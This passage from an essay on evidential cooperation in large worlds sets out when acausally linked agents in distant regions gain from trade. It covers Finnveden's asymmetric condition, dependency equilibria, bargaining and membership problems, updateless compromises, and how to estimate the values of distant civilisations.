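$$k\,b_{\text{other}} > \frac{\ell_{\text{own}}}{\ell_{\text{other}}}\,b_u.$$

An agent may have to favour its own goal by a factor equal to the ratio between its link to agents who share that goal and its link to agents who don't. Oesterheld's suffering reducer, who can add 1 unit to his own goal or 100 to the goals of others, should still help the others unless his link to other suffering reducers is at least 100 times stronger than his link to them. If an agent can do only slightly more for others than for itself, a slightly stronger link to agents who share its goal can be enough to change the choice.

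### When agents face different choices

So far, "cooperating" has meant the same thing for everyone. Oesterheld shows that this can fail even in a simple game about cake. Player 1 has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. The players reason very similarly and can send each other cake, but they can't communicate. All three would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake, and player 3 with two vanilla cakes. But infinitely many other divisions are also better for everyone than keeping what they have. If player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, she can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return, because even identical ways of reasoning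 don't determine which of player 2's acts corresponds to hers.

Oesterheld's remedy is to choose at a more general level. An agent asks what adopting a compromise utility function and acting on it would indicate about the other players' choices, rather than what sending one cake would indicate. Every player faces the choice of whether to adopt such a function, whatever cakes they own.

Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, develops the same idea in more detail. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action. The algorithm he proposes searches for a joint policy that assigns an action to every agent. Each agent should expect to do better by following the policy than by simply pursuing its own values, and the policy should also be Pareto optimal, fair and easy for others to arrive at. The argument for using such an algorithm doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances,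 so Finnveden thinks one agent's decision to use it could be quite analogous to another's.

He then asks when there is a deal that both sides would want. In the example, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. In the paperclip maximiser's region, a paperclip costs \$6 and a staple costs \$1, so the paperclip maximiser can make six staples by giving up one paperclip. In the staple maximiser's region, both cost \$6, so the staple maximiser gives up one staple for each paperclip. The link between their choices is 0.1.

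If these two are alone, no deal works. She has only a 0.1 link to him, so she gains only if he makes more than ten paperclips for each one she gives up. But her six staples are worth only 0.6 of a staple to him after he discounts them for the link, so he won't make even one paperclip.

Now suppose that both kinds of agent are very numerous, and that each has a link of 0.2 to others of its own kind. What an agent gives up in its own region becomes negligible. The main cost is that its choice makes others with the same values 20 percentage points more likely to give something up as well. If there are equally many of both kinds and each staple maximiser makes $k$ paperclips:

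- The paperclip maximisers gain if $0.1k > 0.2$, so $k$ must be above 2.
- The staple maximisers gain if $0.1 \times 6 > 0.2k$, so $k$ must be below 3.

Any $k$ between 2 and 3 works, although every link is exactly as weak as before or only twice as strong. Finnveden's general condition, with P for paperclip maximisers and S for staple maximisers, is

$$\frac{\ell_{PS}\,\ell_{SP}}{\ell_{PP}\,\ell_{SS}} \times \frac{g_S}{c_P} \times \frac{g_P}{c_S} > 1.$$

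Here $\ell_{PS}$ is the link that a paperclip maximiser sees between her own choice and a staple maximiser's, $c_P$ is what she gives up, and $g_S$ is what staple maximisers gain from it. The other symbols are defined the same way. The example gives $(0.01/0.04) \times 6 \times 1 = 1.5$, so a deal exists. The formula also applies to Treutlein's game, in which each type gives up 1 to provide 2. The two gains multiply to 4, so the link between the types has to be more than half the link within each type.

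The condition does not depend on the number of agents on each side, though that number affects the terms. With twice as many paperclip maximisers, $k$ would have to lie between 4 and 6. The condition does not depend on the units of utility either. But it assumes that one side can scale its contribution up or down, that everyone with the same values is in the same situation, and that all of this is common knowledge. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would still be possible with some variation and uncertainty, but he expects them to make fair deals harder to find.

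He also expects the first fraction to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents should have stronger links to those who resemble them, though he hasn't established exactly what agents must believe for this to hold. There could be exceptions on one side. Someone who follows EDT might believe that few people follow it but many future AI systems will, and so see a stronger link to the average AI than to the average person. But those AI systems would then have little reason to see a link to people, which lowers the other half of the fraction.

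### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually predict behaviour with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. This concept rules out trade between regions. If an agent changes its strategy while everyone else's stays fixed, it affects only what it produces in its own region, so in every Nash equilibrium each agent serves only its own goal there. In a correlated equilibrium, players' acts can be correlated, but each player still evaluates her own act by holding the others' behaviour fixed.

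Treutlein instead uses the dependency equilibrium, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced. It is a joint belief about what all agents do, under which every act that an agent might take is at least as good for it as any alternative, given what each act indicates about the others. There is one technical difficulty. If a belief gives an act zero probability, nothing follows about what the others do if someone takes it. The definition therefore requires a sequence of beliefs $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that approaches the final belief and gives every act some probability. For every act $a$ with positive probability in the final belief, and every alternative $a'$,

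$$\lim_{m\to\infty} EU(P_m; a) \ge \lim_{m\to\infty} EU(P_m; a'),$$

where $EU(P_m; a)$ is the agent's expected utility conditional on doing $a$.

In the game with 11 agents, let $P_m$ give probability $1 - 1/m$ to everyone cooperating and $1/m$ to everyone defecting. An agent that cooperates expects 22, and one that defects expects 18. As $m$ grows, the probability that everyone cooperates approaches 1, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Universal defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. With only two agents, cooperation has zero probability in every dependency equilibrium, because defecting is better even when their choices are perfectly linked.

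Spohn proved that in two-player games, an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well in it as in some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends this to many players who are uncertain about one another's types, and to continuous choices such as how to divide a budget. Such results are called folk theorems, after similar ones for repeated games, where players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it in later rounds of the game.

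To illustrate the proof, suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and the deal is that each puts 2 units into Bob's goal, which gives Alice a payoff of 11 and Bob 4. Both are almost certain that they will follow the deal, and both believe that if either does anything else, the other is keeping everything for their own goal. Alice then expects at most 10 from any other act, and Bob at most 3.2, so both follow the deal. This belief deters departures as punishment does in a repeated game, even though neither would ever notice a departure.

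The same argument works for every deal that leaves neither of them worse off than without trade. They could each put 1.25 units into Bob's goal, or 2.5, or anything in between. Even the wasteful arrangement, in which Alice gives Bob's goal 1 unit and Bob gives hers 2, is a dependency equilibrium. So dependency equilibrium shows that trade is consistent with each agent doing what is best by its own values, but it doesn't determine which deal they make.

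It also doesn't show that anyone ought to hold the required belief. Treutlein proves that if agents think their choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain and there is no trade. His definition also assumes that all agents share the same conditional beliefs. He uses this assumption only as a starting point and calls it too restrictive unless something forces the agents to agree, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. The case for trade therefore depends on whether agents in distant regions have reason to believe their choices are linked.

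### Whether humans and aliens reason alike

A natural objection is that humans and aliens have different brains, histories and concepts, so a human's choice is no evidence about an alien's. Perhaps our choices are linked only to those of near-copies of ourselves, who mostly share our values and so have little to trade with us.

Oesterheld is sceptical of this, because decision theories don't specify what an agent should want. An alien that follows EDT can have any values, and can form its conditional beliefs in all kinds of ways. He concedes that it is hard to be sure while decision theory has no agreed formal solution. He also points out that our choice can matter even if most aliens have no link to us. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents have no link to us, but a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 per cent more likely to cooperate. We should then expect 10 million more cooperators.

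Treutlein reaches a similar result by dividing each type into agents who reason as we do and agents whose choices are independent of ours. In a large enough world, the total number of independent agents doesn't matter, only whether their share differs between types. If a smaller share of agents with other values than of agents with our values reason as we do, the effect is the same as if agents with other values were rarer.

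Ten million extra cooperators are therefore good news only if enough of them have different values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too.

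Large numbers multiply the losses as well as the gains, so appealing to them doesn't answer that argument. A defender could answer it in two ways. The first is to argue that the gains are large enough to outweigh the imbalance. If each side's link to the other were a tenth of its link to its own kind, the product of the two gains in Finnveden's formula would have to exceed 100. That is a demanding condition, but agents who have already done nearly all they can for their own goals might meet it.

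The other is that the choice is too abstract for values to make much difference. A suffering reducer and an art lover who both ask whether to adopt a general policy of compromise may reason in the same way, differing only in their goals. This is more convincing for agents who actually decide that way. Someone who cooperates because a particular project appeals to her has learned more about people with her tastes than about art lovers in general. Finnveden also wonders whether a rough human attempt at his algorithm is evidence about the version an advanced civilisation would use, since more sophisticated agents might change it considerably on reflection.

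Some links might be negative, so that our cooperating makes it more likely that certain agents defect. Oesterheld doubts that this is common. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent in the multiverse had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. Mathematics also limits how negative the links can be overall. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. In a large group, the average correlation between pairs can be only very slightly negative, although every pair can be perfectly positively correlated. An individual agent could still be negatively correlated with most of the others, and Oesterheld isn't sure how strong the mathematical argument is.

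An agent also couldn't profit by modifying itself so that its choices are negatively linked to others', hoping to defect while they cooperate. If its decision was already linked to theirs, they would modify themselves too, and if it wasn't, the agent could defect without modifying itself.

### Beliefs that depend on the choice

All of these calculations take the links as given. But if Treutlein is right that an agent makes part of its choice while forming its beliefs about others, it can't estimate $q$ and $q'$ first and choose afterwards.

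Alice, for example, might resolve to accept no deal in which she puts much more than 1.25 units into Bob's goal. If Bob takes her resolution into account and gives way, her resolution is evidence that he will accept her terms, and she should adopt it. But Bob can resolve to insist on nearly 2.5 units, and he should do so if Alice gives way. Neither can work out what their own resolution indicates about the other until they know how the other responds to such resolutions. If both hold out, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.2.

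Max Daniel, the early reader whose scepticism Treutlein quotes, thought that writings on ECL had paid too little attention to this problem. The problem is a more serious objection than the claim that aliens don't resemble us, because it arises even between agents known to reason very similarly. Treutlein replies that, in practice, people need some beliefs about what other agents would do, even though they can't fully solve the problem. A full solution involves open questions about how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished reasoning. He recommends improving those guesses by thinking about what agents believe and imagining how they would bargain.

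The difficulty is smallest when the parties' positions mirror each other. In the opening example, A and B have equal resources and the same diminishing returns, so any reasoning that leads A to hold out for better terms applies equally to B. An even split is the obvious deal, and A only has to judge whether B will follow it. Alice and Bob, however, have different resources and different returns, and nothing in their situation singles out one of the deals between 1.25 and 2.5. Even if Alice is confident that Bob wants to cooperate, she could have no idea what he will do if she puts 1.5 units into his goal.

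## Who takes part in the bargain

An agent in a large universe first has to decide which distant agents to count as parties to the bargain, whereas Alice and Bob knew they were bargaining with each other. The choice matters because every goal the agent agrees to serve takes a share of its resources.

### Conditions of membership

A party's reasoning must be linked to that of other parties, or its cooperation is no evidence of theirs. Oesterheld lists five further conditions:

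- The agent cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own acts or experiences.
- It cares about regions where other parties may live.
- Other parties can work out its values in enough detail to act on them.
- Some of them have the means to serve those values.
- Everyone does better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does.

An agent that meets these conditions can gain from the bargain. To contribute, it must also be able to work out what some of the others value and act on those values, or influence successors who can.

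Oesterheld thinks most people meet the first condition, although only 23.6 per cent of philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey described their values as consequentialist, meaning roughly that they judge acts by their results. Oesterheld's reason is that someone who refuses to lie usually also wants other people to lie less, and a distant agent can help fulfil that wish.

He illustrates the last two conditions with invented species. The Namuhs think about problems like this one even more readily than humans do, but they care only about Namuhs, who can't exist under our physical laws, so nothing we do could matter to them. Another species, made up of brilliant mathematicians, cares only about new mathematical knowledge, and a proof counts only the first time anyone in the multiverse finds it. We are unlikely to find an interesting one before they do.

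A queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples rule separate universes, each with 100 tons of steel. Unlike the paperclip and staple maximisers in Finnveden's example, they are equally good at making both products. For every ton the queen turns into staples, she loses as much as the king gains, so they have nothing to gain from trade. If production became more efficient with volume, both would do worse by splitting their steel between the two products than by specialising in one.

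Treutlein leaves out agents who can't gain, since they have no reason to take part. He adds that if each remaining agent has a possible outcome in which it gains and no one else is worse off, some mixture of those outcomes makes them all better off.

### Help without reciprocity

A party can join the bargain even if it can't help the agents who help it. Suppose A can help only B, B only C, and C only A. Each can either give 5 units of utility to the next party in the ring or produce 2 for itself. (Oesterheld uses the same payoffs, in dollars, for a ring of six.) If all three reason alike, each gets 5 if they help and 2 if they don't.

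B can do nothing for A, but A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. As in the two-agent case, helping is better if the link between A's choice and C's is above 0.4, however long the ring is. On Earth, such a ring could sustain cooperation through repeated play, with each member copying the previous one, but a single member who failed to pass the favour on would end the cooperation.

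If A helps only those who can help it in return, it stops helping B and keeps its 2 units. But A can't help C, so if C reasons the same way, C won't help A. A then ends up with 2 units when it could have had 5.

Oesterheld shows that it may make sense to help an agent who can help nobody. In his example, people stand in a line without knowing their places. Each can give \$5 to the next person or keep \$2. The first person in line receives nothing, and the last has nobody to help. If everyone's choices are perfectly linked, a person who helps gets \$5 unless she is first. Even in a line of two, that averages \$2.50, which is more than \$2, so she should help. The last person therefore receives \$5 even though she can't help anyone.

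One of Oesterheld's cases applies this to separate universes. Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can produce it, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that run like computer programs. But their inhabitants reason as he does and may well care about his world. They can do nothing for Luca, but he can serve their values while giving up little. Oesterheld thinks he should, because helping them is evidence that agents whom Luca can't help are helping him.

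This argument is weaker if agents know their positions. The first person in the line, knowing nobody can help her, keeps her \$2. The second works this out and keeps his, and so on. Similarly, a civilisation that discovers a much weaker one has a reason to spare it if stronger civilisations may exist elsewhere. If it knows it is the strongest, it has no such reason unless it has already committed itself or is updateless.

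The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Acausal trade* takes the opposite view of reciprocity, that two sides can trade only if they are close enough in power for the weaker to offer the stronger something worthwhile. This is plausible for two agents who know their positions and make their help conditional on what the other does. But it doesn't follow for an agent that adopts a general rule without knowing how much it will depend on others who follow the same rule.

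Oesterheld considers it safe to exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because every agent who does can see that this rule won't affect it. He considers any rule that excludes more agents risky, because an agent that looks for ways to exclude others has reason to believe that others are looking for ways to exclude it. He leaves open whether a stronger link to an agent always makes helping it more worthwhile, as it does when two agents can help each other. In the ring it doesn't, since A's gain from helping B depends on A's link to C.

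### Whether more parties are better

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that there are far more possible trading partners than atoms in the visible universe, and that an agent has no description of any of them. This is a serious problem for a trader who needs to simulate a particular partner. It is less serious for cooperation based on similarity, where an agent needs only a rough idea of which values are common among those who reason as it does. Forming that idea still takes work, which increases with each value system the agent considers.

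CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* concludes that widening the bargain doesn't always improve it. Other participants give an agent's goals only a share of their attention, and this share shrinks as more value systems join. An agent with unlimited computing power should include everyone, but any other agent has to weigh the benefit of including another value system against the effort of understanding it.

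Suppose that returns are square-root, as in the opening example, and that several civilisations with different goals have 100 units of resources each, which they split evenly among all the goals in the bargain. The table shows what each goal gains in total, first if understanding the other goals takes no resources, and then if a civilisation must use 10 units to understand each goal other than its own before it can serve it.

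| Number of parties | Understanding is free | Understanding costs 10 units per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 10 |

Five or six parties is best once research is taken into account. With ten, each civilisation uses 90 units on research and does no better than it would without trade.

CLR also infers that the vast number of agents in the universe doesn't provide a strong wager in favour of cooperating. That seems right when additional agents bring new value systems, but not when they share one already in the bargain. The 1,000 art lovers in the earlier wager all have the same goal, so A has to study it only once.

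CLR advises humans to concentrate on the value systems they know well, mostly those they meet on Earth, and to include any others that promise large gains. If we follow that rule, alien civilisations that reason as we do will probably concentrate on the values they know. The rule is narrower than Oesterheld considers safe. The best defence of it is that understanding unfamiliar values takes effort for every party, so every party has the same reason to adopt the rule. Even so, a value system that is hard for everyone to understand would get little help.

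### Counting before or after learning the facts

Parties also have to decide how much weight to give each value system. A natural choice is to weight each one by the number of parties that hold it, but that number may depend on what the parties know when they count.

Suppose ten civilisations have 100 units of resources each. At first, it is equally likely that nine of them want less suffering and one wants art, or the reverse. Then all ten learn that nine want less suffering. If they set the weights in the compromise utility function by what they now know, relieving suffering gets nine times the weight of art. If they set the weights by the prior, the two goals get equal weight. When the value achieved for each goal grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights. Equal weights then give each goal 50 of every 100 units,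 while weights of 9 to 1 give 98.8 units to relieving suffering and 1.2 to art.

| | Gain for relief of suffering | Gain for art | Average gain for either goal, before anyone knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Weights follow the majority | 99.4 | 11.0 | 55.2 |
| Equal weights | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Before learning which values were common, every civilisation would have preferred equal weights. Once this is known, equal weights leave the suffering reducers 19.3 worse off than no trade. An updateless agent keeps the equal weights anyway, because they were part of the best policy as judged before it learned which values were common. This is called an updateless compromise.

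Oesterheld's case for it shows that learning about one's opportunities can have the same effect. Two agents will each choose between a button that sends one cake to themselves and a button that sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Agent 1 values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse, but they don't yet know which kind the buttons will send. If they weight their utilities equally, all the cake will go to whoever likes that kind better. When vanilla and strawberry are equally likely, this gives each agent an expected utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each simply serves itself. Then they learn that the cake will be vanilla, so agent 1 now gets nothing by honouring the deal. If they reset the weights so that both gain, each sends cake to the other, but a policy of doing this would have given each an expected utility of only 1.8 beforehand.

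A further problem arises if an agent's main evidence about which values are common is its own values. Suppose two value systems are equally likely in the prior, but each civilisation concludes from its own values that nine in ten others share them. If they weight the two value systems by these updated beliefs, A puts 98.8 units into relieving suffering and B puts 98.8 into art. They no longer have a common utility function, and almost no trade takes place.

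Treutlein's model avoids this by weighting each type by its prior probability, following a 1972 result by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. One reason is that splitting a type into two with the same values and means shouldn't change the outcome. Another is fairness, since a type with a higher prior probability should occupy more regions on average. The weights can be unequal. In one of his examples, the types have prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and an agent's own type tells it nothing about the others. The bargain raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39.

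Each type's expected gain still depends on its beliefs after it has learned its own values. Treutlein also assumes that parties can bind themselves to the compromise, or that they never learn enough to want to change it. Agents who can't bind themselves and think they might learn enough to want a change still face the dispute.

CLR sees the appeal of the updateless compromise. For example, two brothers who don't yet know which of them will be hungrier would both agree to give the hungrier one more of the pizza. But CLR doubts that humans could keep such an agreement after learning that they had lost by it. It also doubts that there is any original position to return to. Even someone who has hardly thought about an updateless compromise probably has a rough idea of whether it would favour her values. If she commits because she expects to win, her choice is poor evidence that those who expect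 to lose will commit too.

Oesterheld thinks the weights are unlikely to shift much once agents have accounted for a few basic factors. To know that a compromise was bad for its values overall, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the choices parties face throughout the multiverse, and it could infer little about other regions from one unfavourable one. If he is right, the dispute has limited importance for humans. But he warns that any information that did shift the weights could be harmful, and that superrational agents should ideally become updateless before they encounter it.

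### Deals with agents who don't exist

An agent that ignores what it has learned about which values are common could also ignore that it exists. It would then serve the goals of all possible agents, including those who never existed, weighting each agent by a universal prior over values. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, calls such arrangements pre-existence deals and argues that no existing agent has a reason to accept one.

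He objects that the deal comes too late to be profitable. He agrees that an agent should become the kind that leaves the visible prize in Newcomb's problem, because such agents end up with more money. He also thinks that an agent with time to prepare should commit to paying the \$100 in the coin-toss case. But if it first hears of the bet when it learns that the coin landed tails, it has nothing to gain by paying. He compares this with a bet on whether 17 × 19 is 323. An agent might be uncertain for a moment, but it should do the multiplication instead of rushing to commit before it knows the answer.

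Armstrong writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because there was never a time to prepare for a pre-existence deal. Suppose a predictor tells you that you had a 50 per cent chance of being born with radically different values, which you find stupid. You have had your own values for as long as you have existed, so you could never have gained by promising to serve the others.

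A committed updateless agent could reply that she would pay after tails even though doing so doesn't profit her either. Armstrong answers that an agent that rejected the deal would never have a reason to change its mind, and that humans, who aren't idealised agents, needn't accept it or build agents that do. This doesn't resolve the disagreement about standpoints, but it does distinguish a civilisation that learns from astronomy or biology that its values are common, and so could have committed itself earlier, from one that couldn't have because its evidence is its own values or existence.

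Armstrong allows some exceptions. Accepting the deal could be profitable if you might be a simulation that someone is running before the real agent exists, or if a large network of agents enforced the deal. And if every possible world is real, the agents you might have been do exist, and serving their goals is ordinary acausal trade. An infinite universe containing every possible arrangement of matter would have much the same effect for any agent that physics allows. The deal would then differ from ordinary acausal trade only by including agents that physics or logic rules out. Elsewhere in his series, Armstrong asks how agents could come to share the required prior, and how much effort they would have to spend avoiding deals with logically impossible agents.

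### Signs of a badly drawn membership

CLR mainly warns against "superrationalizing", in which the rule an agent thinks it follows differs from the one that actually guides it. It imagines two groups. The Straightforwardists have priorities that most parties share, so they look for projects that benefit many value systems at once. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and worry about being overlooked, so they put most of their effort into an even rarer value system. Each group assumes that everyone else will adopt its rule. But each chose its rule because of its own position, and parties in other positions will choose differently, so neither group will get the help it expects.

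Oesterheld suggests testing any decision by asking whether superrational agents with other values would plausibly make it too. In the ring, A fails this test if it excludes B for being unhelpful but would object to C excluding A for the same reason.

If a party does worse than it would without trade, that is another sign that the membership or weights may be wrong. That party has no reason to stay, and the others might do better in a smaller group. Under an updateless compromise, however, a party can end up worse off from a bargain that was worth joining. Agent 1 gets no cake when the machine turns out to make vanilla, but it accepted that risk for the chance of getting all the strawberry. The membership or weights are at fault if a party could have expected to lose from the start.

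## Finding out what distant agents value

In the opening example, civilisation A knew that B wanted art. A real civilisation has to use evidence from its own region to infer the other parties' values, and to estimate how common each set of values is and what resources its holders have.

People often want different things nearby and far away. In an example from Oesterheld, many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter smoked it regularly. He distinguishes such "near values" from "far values", which concern remote places and people. B's citizens will never live alongside anyone in A's region, so A needs to know only their far values. Oesterheld includes among these every preference that guides an agent's choices, moral or not. If A served only the moral preferences of others, that would be evidence that others serve only A's, and A would lose help with everything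 else it cares about.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Most people can't describe their own values in detail, yet they manage to help one another.

### Sources of evidence

Oesterheld suggests starting with values that humans hold and asking whether evolution or culture would tend to produce them elsewhere. He claims only that this gives "at least weak evidence" about what other parties want.

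Almost every agent in the multiverse either evolved or descends from agents that did, so natural selection should have produced some of the same values repeatedly. Holding a grudge, for example, benefits only animals that live in groups and can remember who wronged them, and a species that builds a civilisation probably does both. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can return a favour. The weakest step is extending this concern to agents in other regions, since they cannot reciprocate directly and selection explains concern for those who can. Oesterheld also expects many long-lasting civilisations to create artificial superintelligence, whose values may differ from its makers' if its goals are hard to program.

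Psychology offers more direct evidence about far values. According to construal level theory, people think about remote things in a similar, abstract way, whether the distance is in space, in time or between social groups. If so, what people want for the distant future is a guide to what they want for distant civilisations. In a 2013 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, participants imagined society in 2050 after changes such as legal marijuana or a large increase in the proportion of atheists. They supported a change if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered much less consistently. This suggests that distant parties might care more about whether people here are kind than about how happy they are.

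But Bain and colleagues didn't ask participants to judge overall welfare, so kindness may have served as a proxy for it. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist would also disagree about what moral behaviour is. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration until others replicate it. Extending the finding to aliens adds more uncertainty because it assumes that they also think abstractly about remote things. He finds this assumption plausible because planning ahead and forming large societies seem to require such thinking.

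The parties to the bargain may not be typical of their species, so he also considers people who are inclined to this kind of reasoning. Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers is little help, because the strongest correlations he reports between an answer to Newcomb's problem and any other view are about 0.15. Surveys of the forum LessWrong are more informative. In 2012 and 2013, members who would take only the closed box outnumbered those who would take both by about ten to one. Surveys of LessWrong and related communities also found few conservatives, many consequentialists, and more concern for animals than is usual in Western countries.

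But these people picked up their decision theory and much of their ethics from the same community, so the combination may be an accident of that community's history. They are also early adopters. Oesterheld compares them to people who used computers in 1970, whose unusual skills and interests were little help in predicting what the computer users of later decades would be like.

### Which civilisations last and spread

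Some values may be common among young civilisations but rare among those that survive to control large resources. Our galaxy seems to have had enough planets and time to produce many civilisations, yet we see no others, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step from lifeless matter to space colonisation is very hard to pass. Oesterheld points out in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* that the implications for values depend on which steps are hard.

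If complex cells rarely evolve, civilisations are rare, but this doesn't affect their values. If most civilisations destroy themselves in wars, the survivors will tend to be peaceful. Dangerous technologies would favour careful civilisations that coordinate well. But if most civilisations never want to leave home, the adventurous ones will end up with the most influence. Oesterheld calls his examples speculative. Caution and adventurousness may conflict, and nobody knows which filter matters most, so we can't yet infer much about any particular value from this evidence.

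*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values are better suited to a race for space than others, so, other things being equal, they should be over-represented among the civilisations that expand most. If one civilisation in ten wants to expand, and each of these acquires 1,000 times the resources of one that stays at home, the expanders will hold 99 per cent of all resources. *The convergent path to the stars* similarly argues that a series of races and filters should narrow the range of likely values among the agents who shape space-faring civilisations.

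How much this narrows the range depends on why a civilisation expands. A and B would both have reason to expand, because more territory would let A prevent more suffering and B make more art. Selection for expansion would remove civilisations that want to be left alone, but might not favour either A or B over the other.

### One's own values as a single sample

A knows its own values before it studies any other party. If it can regard itself as a random draw from the parties, its values are evidence about theirs. The mere existence of a suffering reducer like A is not evidence about the other parties' values, because a large enough universe would contain some suffering reducers however rare they were.

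Suppose every party wants either less suffering or more art, and let $s$ be the share that wants less suffering. A doesn't know $s$, but its initial beliefs have a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely they spread around that mean. The chance that a randomly drawn party wants less suffering is $s$ itself, so Bayes' rule gives more weight to larger values of $s$ once A takes its own values into account. Its new estimate is

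$$\frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The more uncertain A was about the share, the further its own values should move the estimate:

| A's initial belief about the share that wants less suffering | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly half | 50% | 50% |
| Every share is equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| It is either 90% or 10% | 50% | 82% |
| It is either everyone or nobody | 50% | 100% |

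The civilisations in the earlier example, which assumed that nine in ten others shared their values, must therefore have begun by expecting one set of values to be much more common than the other. If A and B instead begin by treating every possible share of civilisations with their values as equally likely, they end up giving their own goals twice the weight of the other's. A then puts 80 units into relieving suffering and 20 into art, and B does the reverse. Each goal gains 13.4 in total, slightly less than the 14.1 it would gain from an even split.

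A single sample is even less informative when there are more than two possible goals. Suppose there are ten, and A initially considers every way of dividing the parties among them equally likely. Taking its own values into account raises its estimate of the share of parties with its goal from 10 to 18 per cent. A should then think its goal twice as common as each of the others, while expecting 82 per cent of parties to want something else.

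Humans can observe more than one set of values, but the people they observe aren't independent samples. Suppose a suffering reducer surveys 100 people on Earth, herself included, and finds that 30 share her goal and 70 want art. If the survey is worth $n$ independent draws, and she initially considered every share equally likely, her estimate is

$$\frac{1 + 0.3n}{2 + n}.$$

If the survey is treated as a hundred independent draws, it gives an estimate of 30 per cent. But these people share a biology and much of their history, so it might count as only two, which gives 40 per cent. Either way, she should think her goal is less common than art, although her own values alone would have suggested 67 per cent. The survey already includes her values, so she can't count them again as separate evidence.

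These estimates cover the number of parties, not their resources. If art lovers tend to expand and suffering reducers tend to stay where they are, A could be right about each group's share of the parties and still be badly wrong about who controls the most territory.

### Present values and values after reflection

Oesterheld asks whether an agent should serve the values that distant parties hold now or those they would hold after learning more and thinking longer. In one example, a woman asks Steve for a drink from his glass, not knowing that the water is poisoned. Most people would say he shouldn't let her have it, because she wouldn't want it if she knew. Similarly, someone who approves of eating meat might change her mind after learning about factory farms.

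Correcting a mistake of fact seems safe in the poisoned-water case, but moral arguments are harder to deal with. They can change people's minds without teaching them any new facts, and some persuade by trickery. Their order also matters. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even philosophers judged thought experiments differently depending on the order in which they were presented. A person might settle on different positions depending on which argument she heard first, so there may be no single set of values that she would reach on reflection.

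We may also be too quick to assume that others would agree with us if they thought harder. Oesterheld admits that he might expect environmentalists to favour intervening in nature once they had considered how much wild animals suffer. But he wouldn't want an environmentalist to decide, by the same reasoning, that he would come to love untouched nature if he spent enough time in it, and then "help" him by spreading wilderness to other planets.

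His answer is to correct a party's values only in ways that party would approve of, since doing so is evidence that others will treat our values as we want. He concedes that this solves the problem only in theory, because it is very hard to find out which methods of correction distant parties would accept. He expects most of them to prefer reflective values, but some people welcome moral debate mainly because they expect to win it. They can't all win, and those who learned they would lose might no longer want their values revised.

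Reflection could also remove the difference between near and far values, which some might regard as a bias. Oesterheld doesn't think either abstract or concrete thinking is always better for making moral judgements. Many agents might object to removing the difference.

If reflection led all rational agents to the same values, they would have little to trade. Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, expect this convergence. Oesterheld sees no sign of it among people who agree about decision theory. For example, Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik both reject a purely causal approach, but their values differ considerably.

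The case for using reflective values is strongest when a party has plainly made a factual mistake. When the correction depends on a contested moral argument, one can at least observe present values, and relying on them gives the estimator less opportunity to substitute her own.

### Common errors and their signs

Anyone estimating what distant agents value may mistake human concerns for universal ones. People can easily invent an evolutionary story for almost any human custom, but a story that would explain the opposite custom equally well is no evidence that distant agents share the custom. An estimate that closely matches the values of whoever made it is also a warning sign.

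The opposite danger is to overlook values that are rare on Earth. Many people hold most of the Bible's moral views, and many hold most of the Quran's, but few hold a mixture. Oesterheld suspects that this is partly an accident. If history had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough multiverse it does so somewhere. When a value is popular because of a founder or a chance event, its popularity on Earth is a poor guide to how common it is elsewhere.

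CLR suggests starting with how many people on Earth hold each set of values and take this kind of cooperation seriously, and how much influence they have, then flattening the distribution to allow for such accidents. It gives no formula, but proposes using surveys of moral intuitions, perhaps including those of people who reject superrationality. Treating 100 people as two independent draws similarly moves the estimate for suffering reduction from 30 per cent back towards 50 per cent. CLR also notes that simple systems such as utilitarianism are probably better known than parochial ones, so an estimator could easily mistake familiar values for common ones.

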